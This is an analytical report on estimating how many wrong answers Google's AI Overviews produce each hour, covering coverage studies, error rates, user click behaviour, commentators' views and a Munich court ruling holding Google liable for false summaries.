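The next table combines each measurement with five trillion searches and an error rate of 9%.

| Source | Date | What was counted | Coverage | Wrong answers an hour |
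|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | 68,879 different searches by an American panel | 18% | 9 million |
| Semrush | November 2025 | More than 10 million keywords | 15.7% | 8 million |
| Ahrefs | Published November 2025 | 146 million results pages | 20.5% | 11 million |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 5,000 real users' queries | 51.5% | 26 million |
| BrightEdge | February 2026 | Tracked keywords, number undisclosed | 48% | 25 million |
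| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending searches | 13.7% | 7 million |
| Similarweb | July 2026 | Not explained | 43% | 22 million |
| Semrush | July 2026 | Tracked keywords | 48% | 25 million |

### Why the measurements differ

Growth over time cannot explain the whole spread, because three trackers reported 16%, 21% and 45% for roughly the same month. The mix of queries matters more. In the study by Grossman and colleagues, AI Overviews appeared for 17.4% of product searches taken from Amazon and 94.6% of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They appeared for 8.1% of trending searches and 93.8% of political ones.

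A researcher can therefore find almost any rate of AI Overviews, depending on the queries chosen. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports AI Overviews for 97.0% of 499 English queries and 97.6% of 499 Chinese ones. Agnoli and colleagues got them for nearly all their health questions. Neither result is a good guide to how often they appear in a typical hour on Google, when many people are looking for a shop, a football score or a login page. Semrush found AI Overviews on 26% of science keywords in November 2025 but on less than 3% of those about shopping or property.

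Studies also differ in whether they count distinct queries or total searches. Suppose 900 people search for "facebook" and see no AI Overview, while ten different questions are each searched by ten people, who all see one. AI Overviews then appear for ten of the 11 distinct queries (91%) but only 100 of the 1,000 searches (10%). The hourly estimate depends on the share of total searches, but most of the measurements are shares of distinct queries. Pew's 18% is a share of distinct searches, and a keyword tracker normally gives the same weight to a phrase used by a million people as to one used by a dozen.

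Counting distinct queries probably overstates coverage, because the most popular searches tend to be short, and short searches seldom bring up an AI Overview. Among trending searches, it raised coverage only from 13.7% to 16.0%. Semrush reports that nearly 60% of keywords with an AI Overview get 100 or fewer searches a month, which suggests a larger effect, but nobody can calculate its size without the same percentage for keywords that show no AI Overview.

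The five trillion searches are worldwide, but Pew and Xu and colleagues measured how often AI Overviews appear in the United States, where the feature has existed longest. Similarweb's "more than 40%" is also an American figure. If Google shows AI Overviews less often elsewhere, applying these rates to all five trillion searches overstates the worldwide total.

### Coverage and the error rate depend on each other

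Multiplying average coverage by an average error rate works only if the error rate applies to the AI Overviews that Google shows. Google chooses which searches get an AI Overview, so when it extends the feature, the new ones appear on searches that did not have one before, and those searches may be harder or easier to answer than the rest.

The effect can be large. Suppose summaries appear on 20% of searches and 6% of them are wrong, which makes 6.8 million wrong answers an hour. Google then extends them to half of all searches. If 12% of the added summaries are wrong, the total rises to 27 million. If only 2% are wrong, it rises to 10 million. Assuming the error rate stayed at 6% would give 17 million in either case.

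The hidden summaries in the baby-care audit suggest that expansion could raise the error rate. But much of the recent expansion seems to be into searches without a difficult question, which could lower it. Informational searches fell from 91.3% of Semrush's keywords with an AI Overview in January 2025 to 57.1% in October, while searches for a particular website or company rose from 0.7% to 10.3%.

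That trend may have sped up in 2026. DemandSphere, another seller of tracking software, reported in *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) that the share of brand-name keywords with an AI Overview stayed near 27% for most of the month, jumped to 90.5% on 27 September and then remained above 80%. What a well-known company sells is probably easier to get right than the year a museum opened. If so, coverage could rise a lot while the number of wrong answers rose only a little.

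Oumi's 9% error rate applies most directly to AI Overviews that answer a factual question. In the sample of trending searches, only 36% of AI Overviews responded to a question. If AI Overviews appear on 13.7% of searches, that share would be 28 million summaries an hour, about 2.5 million of them wrong. The other 50 million summaries would add 1.5 million wrong answers an hour at a 3% error rate, or 4.5 million at 9%. We can't tell from Oumi's test which of those rates is closer.

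### What has changed since February 2026

Google now handles more searches than when Oumi ran its test, but it has not said how many more. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that queries were "at an all-time high". Three months later, he said that usage had set another record during the football World Cup. Every additional trillion searches a year would raise the hourly estimate by a fifth, but the record may be only slightly above the old level, in which case the estimate would hardly change.

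Google has also changed its models several times. PPC Land (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash became the default in AI Mode on 19 May, but the announcement did not cover AI Overviews. In July Google began using the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in Search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Latest Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) says AI Overviews probably use it too, but this is the writer's assumption.

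The latest change is better documented. Stein (2026) announced Gemini 4 Hydrogen for Google Search worldwide on 12 November, in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* that the model is now the default in AI Mode and answers the hardest AI Overview questions.

Nobody appears to have repeated Oumi's test on any of these models. Common Sense Media's test of current facts comes closest, but its sample was too small to show whether accuracy had changed since February. Agnoli and colleagues' health results from September are not comparable with Oumi's. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, as Gemini 3 did compared with Gemini 2. But if coverage rose from 20% to 43%, the error rate would have to fall from 9% to about 4% to keep the number of wrong answers the same.

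Google's merger of AI Overviews with AI Mode, announced in May in *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), also affects the count. Users can now type a follow-up question under an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, which had more than a billion monthly users by May. In October 2026, AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of the searches in Similarweb's data, according to *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026).

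6.8% of 571 million searches an hour is about 39 million. If AI Mode were wrong as often as AI Overviews were in February, it would add 3.5 million wrong answers an hour that the Times's estimate did not include. That error rate is a guess. AI Mode did better than AI Overviews on Common Sense Media's questions with a false premise, and its conversations are harder to score because one mistake can carry over into several replies.

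### From answers shown to answers believed

Not everyone who is shown a wrong summary reads it, believes it or acts on it. Pew's panel data partly show what people do after seeing an AI Overview. Chapekis and colleagues grouped these actions using the time and address of the next page each person visited. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

| Next action | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
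|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the AI Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to another site | about 65% | about 69% |

If people behave the same way when the summary is wrong as when it is right, about 100,000 of every 10 million wrong AI Overviews lead to a click on a cited source and 800,000 to a click on an ordinary result. In another 2.6 million cases, the user ends the session. This assumption is reasonable for mistakes that look plausible, such as a date that is off by a year, because the reader has no reason to react differently.

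The 1% figure suggests that very few people check the sources. It may be slightly too low, because the researchers recorded only the first three links in each AI Overview, and on a phone the sources may stay hidden until the user taps "Show more". Pichai told investors in July 2026 that AI features in Search send "billions of clicks" to websites every week. If AI Overviews appear on 43% of searches, two billion clicks would equal about 5% of the AI Overviews shown in a week, and some of those clicks come from AI Mode. By either measure, at least nine in ten AI Overviews lead to no click on a source.

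People who don't click a link after reading an AI Overview don't necessarily believe it. Stephen Punwasi could see that the one about Hulk Hogan was doubtful from the newspaper headline directly beneath it. Such accidental corrections may be getting rarer, because readers often have to scroll past the AI Overview to reach the first ordinary result. BrightEdge found that AI Overviews averaged about 1,200 pixels in height in February 2026, while a standard desktop screen fits roughly 900.

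Ended sessions are just as ambiguous. Pew counted a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds or more. That person may have accepted the answer, given up or answered a phone call. Sessions also ended after 16 percent of visits to pages without an AI Overview, so only the extra ten points on pages with one could be due to the summary. That is 1 million of the 10 million.

Even those ten points may have another cause, because the searches that show AI Overviews differ from those that don't. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for each person's habits and for the length and form of the query. For short keyword searches, an AI Overview was still associated with about half the odds of clicking a result and 60% higher odds of ending the session. For searches that began with a question word, the odds of ending the session were about a fifth to a third higher with an AI Overview.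 People who ask a question often stop after seeing the results page, with or without an AI Overview. Since Oumi's error rate comes from questions, the smaller difference is more relevant here.

Pew's researchers make no causal claim. They also reran the searches weeks later, so some people they classed as having seen an AI Overview may not have seen one. Semrush followed a set of keywords that had no AI Overview in May 2025 but did in October. The share of searches for those keywords that ended without a click fell from 33.8% to 31.5%. Unlike Pew's comparison, this one holds the keywords constant, but other changes on Google between May and October could have affected the result.

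Google wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over a year. This does not rule out a fall in clicks per search, because Google also says people are searching more. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that website owners have been able to see how many clicks their pages get from AI Overviews since December 2026. These data will improve estimates of how often people open a source, but not of how often they believe a summary.

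None of these studies asked people what they believed after reading a wrong AI Overview. If half of 10 million wrong summaries an hour were read, half of those readers believed them and one believer in a hundred acted on the mistake, 25,000 people an hour would act on a false answer. All three fractions are invented, and changing any of them by a factor of ten changes the result by the same factor. The subject of the search matters at least as much as the number. A reader will probably never act on the wrong opening year for the Marley museum, but may act within minutes on wrong advice about a missed dose of warfarin.

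## How did outside commentators read the figure?

Most commentators accepted Oumi's estimate that 9% of answers were wrong, but disagreed about how bad that is. Critics emphasised the number of wrong answers, the weak sources and the readers who never check. Others thought 91% accuracy was decent. Almost nobody asked how well people would have done with ordinary search results, and no study appears to have measured this. In May 2026 a German court held Google liable for false AI Overviews, but it did not rely on any error rate.

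### The count or the percentage?

David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that people should worry less about the accuracy rate than about the scale, which he called "misinformation operating at industrial scale". The technology blogger Lauren Weinstein, in *Why Google Search AI Overviews Are a "Misinformation Machine"*, calls 9% a generous estimate and argues that even a small percentage of Google's traffic is a vast number of people. Landymore also played down the 91% accuracy rate and pointed to the five trillion searches.

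A raw count of wrong answers mostly reflects how much people use a product. If half of all searches show an AI Overview and 9% of the overviews are wrong, Google shows about 26 million wrong answers an hour and 260 million right ones, and doubling the number of overviews would double both. The count can rise while the product improves. The error rate Oumi measured fell from 15% in October to 9% in February, but the number of wrong answers would still have risen if Google had shown over two thirds more AI Overviews in February.

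The count is less dramatic per user. Five million to 26 million wrong answers an hour, divided among 2.5 billion monthly users, is an average of between one and eight per user each month.

Weinstein would reply that "it's NOT the CORRECT answers we have to worry about", because the damage comes from the wrong ones that people act on. This is true for the person harmed, since someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine isn't helped by the correct answers ten other people got. But it doesn't settle whether Google should show the summaries, because correct answers can prevent harm too.

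The count also gives every mistake the same weight. According to The Decoder, one AI Overview in the Times article named the Neuse River as the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, instead of the Little River. That error would count as much as each of the AI Overviews in the German case, which accused a publishing house of fraud. A count of harmful errors would be far more useful, but nobody has one for Google as a whole.

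The critics have a better case for singling out Google. It had 92% of all AI search traffic as of August 2025, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), so its choices about accuracy affect most AI searches.

### Is 91% a good score?

Pratik Verma of Okahu told the Times that Google's technology was about as accurate as other leading systems. Barry Schwartz, who runs Search Engine Roundtable, wrote that 91% did not seem very inaccurate. Schwartz also mocked Google's statement that the study had "serious holes", writing "So does a donut" in reply.

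Oumi tested only Google, so its results can't show how AI Overviews compare with rival products. Verma's view is plausible, given that Gemini 3 Pro beat 14 other models on Google's own test with web search. But AI Overviews should meet a higher standard than chatbots, because people who open a chatbot have chosen to ask an AI, whereas an AI Overview appears above the results of a search they would have made anyway. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon told Ortiz that this placement is a "huge liability" for Google and that a separate tab would be "slightly" better.

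The evidence that AI Overviews have improved is stronger, at least for accuracy. The error rate fell by two fifths between Oumi's two rounds of testing, although the share of answers with unsupported claims rose. The Decoder adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points below Gemini 3's in an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. But that index compares models, and a better model can improve AI Overviews only once Google uses it there.

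Bader doubts that the problem will ever go away, because hallucination is "a fundamental property" of how language models generate text. He told Ortiz that the models predict the next word and do not look facts up in a database. That description fits a model on its own better than it fits AI Overviews, which start from a search. Even if some errors are inevitable, the lowest achievable rate could be 8% or 0.1%.

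### Would people do better with links alone?

The Decoder asked whether users end up with more correct information than they would without AI Overviews. Websites contain mistakes too. Judging the 9% figure requires knowing how many people would have found a wrong answer, or no answer, from the links alone.

In some of the Times's examples, the AI Overview misled readers more than ordinary search results would have, but in others the difference is less clear. When Stephen Punwasi searched for Hulk Hogan's death, the first ordinary result had the news in its headline, so the AI Overview made things worse. In the Bob Marley museum example, the Wikipedia entry gave both 1986 and 1987, so a reader who skipped the AI Overview could easily have picked the wrong year too.

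An experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, comes closest to the comparison. They used a browser extension to change what people saw on Google's results page. Their preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), was to randomly assign about 1,500 people to one of three versions of the page for a month, starting on 7 January 2026. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, unlike Pew's.

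PPC Land reported the results from the June revision, which covers 1,065 people who used Chrome on desktop computers. AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements did not change, and the summaries did not improve people's experience of searching.

That last result is awkward for Google, since you might expect people to notice if a feature saved them much time or trouble. But it doesn't answer The Decoder's question, because the reported results cover clicks and experience, not whether people ended up with the right answer, and someone who believes a false date may still be satisfied.

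Other studies compare what Google shows rather than what people learn. *The Rise of AI Search* tracks how much AI search people are exposed to, using 2.8 million AI and traditional results from 24,000 searches in 243 countries. Hu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with featured snippets on baby care, but did not establish which were right. In an article published by the ADM+S Centre, the Australian researchers who searched for conspiracy theories acknowledge that ranked lists of links "are not foolproof either".

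Even a good experiment might not have a simple result. Suppose that of 100 people who see an AI Overview, 91 come away with the right answer and nine with a wrong one. Of another 100 who see only links, 85 find the right answer, four find a wrong one and 11 give up. In this invented example, AI Overviews would produce more correct beliefs and more false ones. The extra correct answers would be worth the extra errors for questions about baseball players, but not for questions about drug doses, where having no answer is safer than having a wrong one.

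### A car that goes out of control

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, applied a much stricter standard. In a post on X that Webb reproduces, he compared searching with AI to driving a car that randomly stops responding to the driver 10% of the time, which nobody would buy on the grounds that it is 90% reliable.

The analogy works in one important respect, since failures come without warning and add up with use. If each answer has a 9% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, someone who looks up ten facts has a 61% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.91¹⁰).

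Marcus's car analogy breaks down over the consequences of an error. A car that leaves the road injures people at once, while a false date does nothing until someone relies on it, and even then it usually does little harm. The reader also has time to check. And the errors are not entirely random. AI Overviews went wrong on about half of Common Sense Media's questions with a false premise, for example, so a careful user can learn which kinds of question to distrust, while drivers of Marcus's car cannot learn when to distrust it.

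Engineers generally accept fewer failures where a failure does more damage. By the same principle, the acceptable error rate for AI Overviews would depend on the topic. An error rate of 9% may be tolerable for questions about the year a museum opened, but not for questions about medicines. Google says it tries not to show AI Overviews for highly sensitive topics, but Agnoli and colleagues still got one for 96% of their health questions. Marcus's comparison is more accurate for such questions.

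### Can readers tell which answers are wrong?

Manos Koukoumidis of Oumi considers the unsupported answers as important as the wrong ones, because readers cannot confirm even a true answer from sources that do not support it. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI answers are wrong 1 in 10 times* similarly argues that the errors are hard to notice because most are subtle, such as missing context, rather than bizarre.

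Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia Business School, puts part of the blame on users. He told Ortiz that many people know AI Overviews are right only 90% of the time but still assume that each of their own searches falls within the 90%. That is a reasonable guess about any one search, since it will be right nine times out of ten, but it is a mistake to treat it as certain, especially when a lot depends on the answer.

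Checking everything would be a mistake too. Suppose a check takes one minute and reveals any error in the answer. At an error rate of 9%, checking is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer would waste more than about 11 minutes (1 ÷ 0.09). If the linked pages reveal only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 22 minutes. Poor sources therefore give people good reason to check less, which makes it harder to blame users alone. Oumi's figures may exaggerate this effect, since a reader can sometimes confirm the main answer of an ungrounded summary.

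Few people seem to check AI answers. Landymore cites a report in which only 8% of users double-checked an AI's answer, and an experiment in which people followed an AI's wrong answers nearly 80% of the time. Landymore presents both as findings about AI in general, so the numbers may differ for AI Overviews. Pew's panel clicked a source on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

Sap's research suggests that the wording of a response greatly affects whether people trust it. In one experiment that Ortiz describes, participants saw trivia questions with only the opening words of a response, but not the answer. Nearly 90% trusted the response when the opening expressed certainty, while about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves when it expressed doubt.

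Google could apply this by wording AI Overviews less confidently, but that would help only if the doubt appeared in the right places. Toubia is sceptical that it would. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a high probability shows that the word is common in such a context, not that the statement is true. Disagreement among the sources could also indicate where doubt is warranted. In the Marley case, the summary could have mentioned that Wikipedia gave two different years.

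### Publishers and their stake in the result

News publishers used the test to support a long-standing complaint. Danielle Coffey leads the News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 American news outlets, including the New York Post. Coffey said in the Post's report on the test, reposted in Awesome Capital's *Google's AI Overviews spew millions of false answers per hour* (2026), that publishers spend heavily on fact-checking, while Google produces AI Overviews "with no oversight or accountability". She said summaries that draw on nearly every source on the internet "simply cannot be trusted".

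Coffey's members lose money when people stop clicking. The previous summer, in Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025), Coffey had called Google's use of their articles "parasitic" because Google pays nothing for them and publishers can't refuse without disappearing from search. The 39.8% drop in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured shows that the threat is real. The New York Times, which commissioned the test, is also a publisher and is suing OpenAI over copyright.

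This interest is a reason to check the publishers' claims but not to dismiss them. Coffey's contrast between fact-checked journalism and unreliable summaries may well be fair, but Oumi did not measure how often news articles are wrong. More accurate AI Overviews would not solve the publishers' problem and could make it worse, because people would have even less reason to open an article. The Decoder suspects that 90% accuracy is already enough for most users not to click through.

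### Who should do the testing?

Bader wants companies that deploy AI on this scale to pay for independent audits, and Sap also wants outsiders to do the testing. Ortiz links their demands to a wider debate, citing a 2024 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The institute found that testing of AI models is voluntary and that companies decide how much access to give, so the quality of testing varies.

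Paying an auditor would not by itself remove the conflict of interest that concerns Sap, because the auditor would have a reason to please Google. The auditor would at least need to choose the questions and be free to publish the results. Access may matter more than money, since Oumi could afford to run its test but had to disguise its program as an ordinary browser to get past Google's defences.

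### The German ruling

On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making false claims in AI Overviews about a Munich publishing house, which has 12 imprints, and one of its subsidiaries. According to the full German judgment, LG München I (2026), when someone typed the publishing house's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", the German word for a scam. On 20 and 26 January, searches with both terms produced AI Overviews that began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious practices, including luring customers into subscriptions they had not knowingly agreed to.

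Google's AI had mixed the publisher up with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher, and none of the linked pages connected them with those companies. The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, a search on 10 February produced a similar summary.

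German courts normally treat a search engine as a go-between that has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that this protection does not cover AI Overviews. They treated the text as Google's own statement because Google's AI had written an answer in its own words and structure, and had made claims that appeared in none of the sources. They added that people need search results to find their way around the internet, but can manage without an AI summary.

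Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that whoever makes a statement is still responsible for it, even if readers can disprove it. They compared an AI Overview to a newspaper's front page, for which the publisher is liable even if the full story inside corrects a false impression. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if people had to check every link. At least in law, their reasoning contradicts Toubia's suggestion that users are partly at fault.

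The ruling is narrower than headlines about liability for "false answers" suggest. It is a preliminary injunction against specific claims. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but the court awarded no damages. The judges rejected two of the publishers' requests and made Google pay 80% of the costs. Because these publishers had complained, the judges left open whether Google must check an AI Overview before anyone complains. The case concerned companies' reputations, so nobody could use it to sue over an error in a museum's opening year unless the error violated someone's rights.

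Google told reporters it would appeal, according to Connor's Deutsche Welle report, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026), which misdates the judgment to 12 June. No decision on an appeal appears to have been published since.

Other German courts may see the matter differently. On 1 June, LG Berlin II (2026) decided a perfume company's case over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two cases, the Berlin judges held that users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial statements. The two decisions do not directly conflict, because the Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition.

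In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on an Oxford law blog, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the Munich view. The post cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm but does not mention Berlin. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could settle part of the question.

The Times and Oumi figures played no visible part in the Munich case. The publishers first complained two months before the Times article appeared. The hearing took place 16 days after the article, but the judgment contains no reference to the newspaper, Oumi or any error rate. The judges had to decide whether particular statements about two companies were lawful, which did not depend on the accuracy of other AI Overviews. Google's statement after the ruling, that the vast majority of its answers are accurate, is irrelevant for the same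 reason.

Journalists instead linked the study to the German ruling. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, an Engadget article, mentions "a recent study" of errors and unsupported claims directly under the headline. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites Oumi's 91% figure and warns that Google could face serious legal trouble if enough of the wrong answers defame someone. Nobody knows how many do. If one in a million did, 5 to 26 million wrong answers an hour would mean about 120 to 620 defamatory answers a day.
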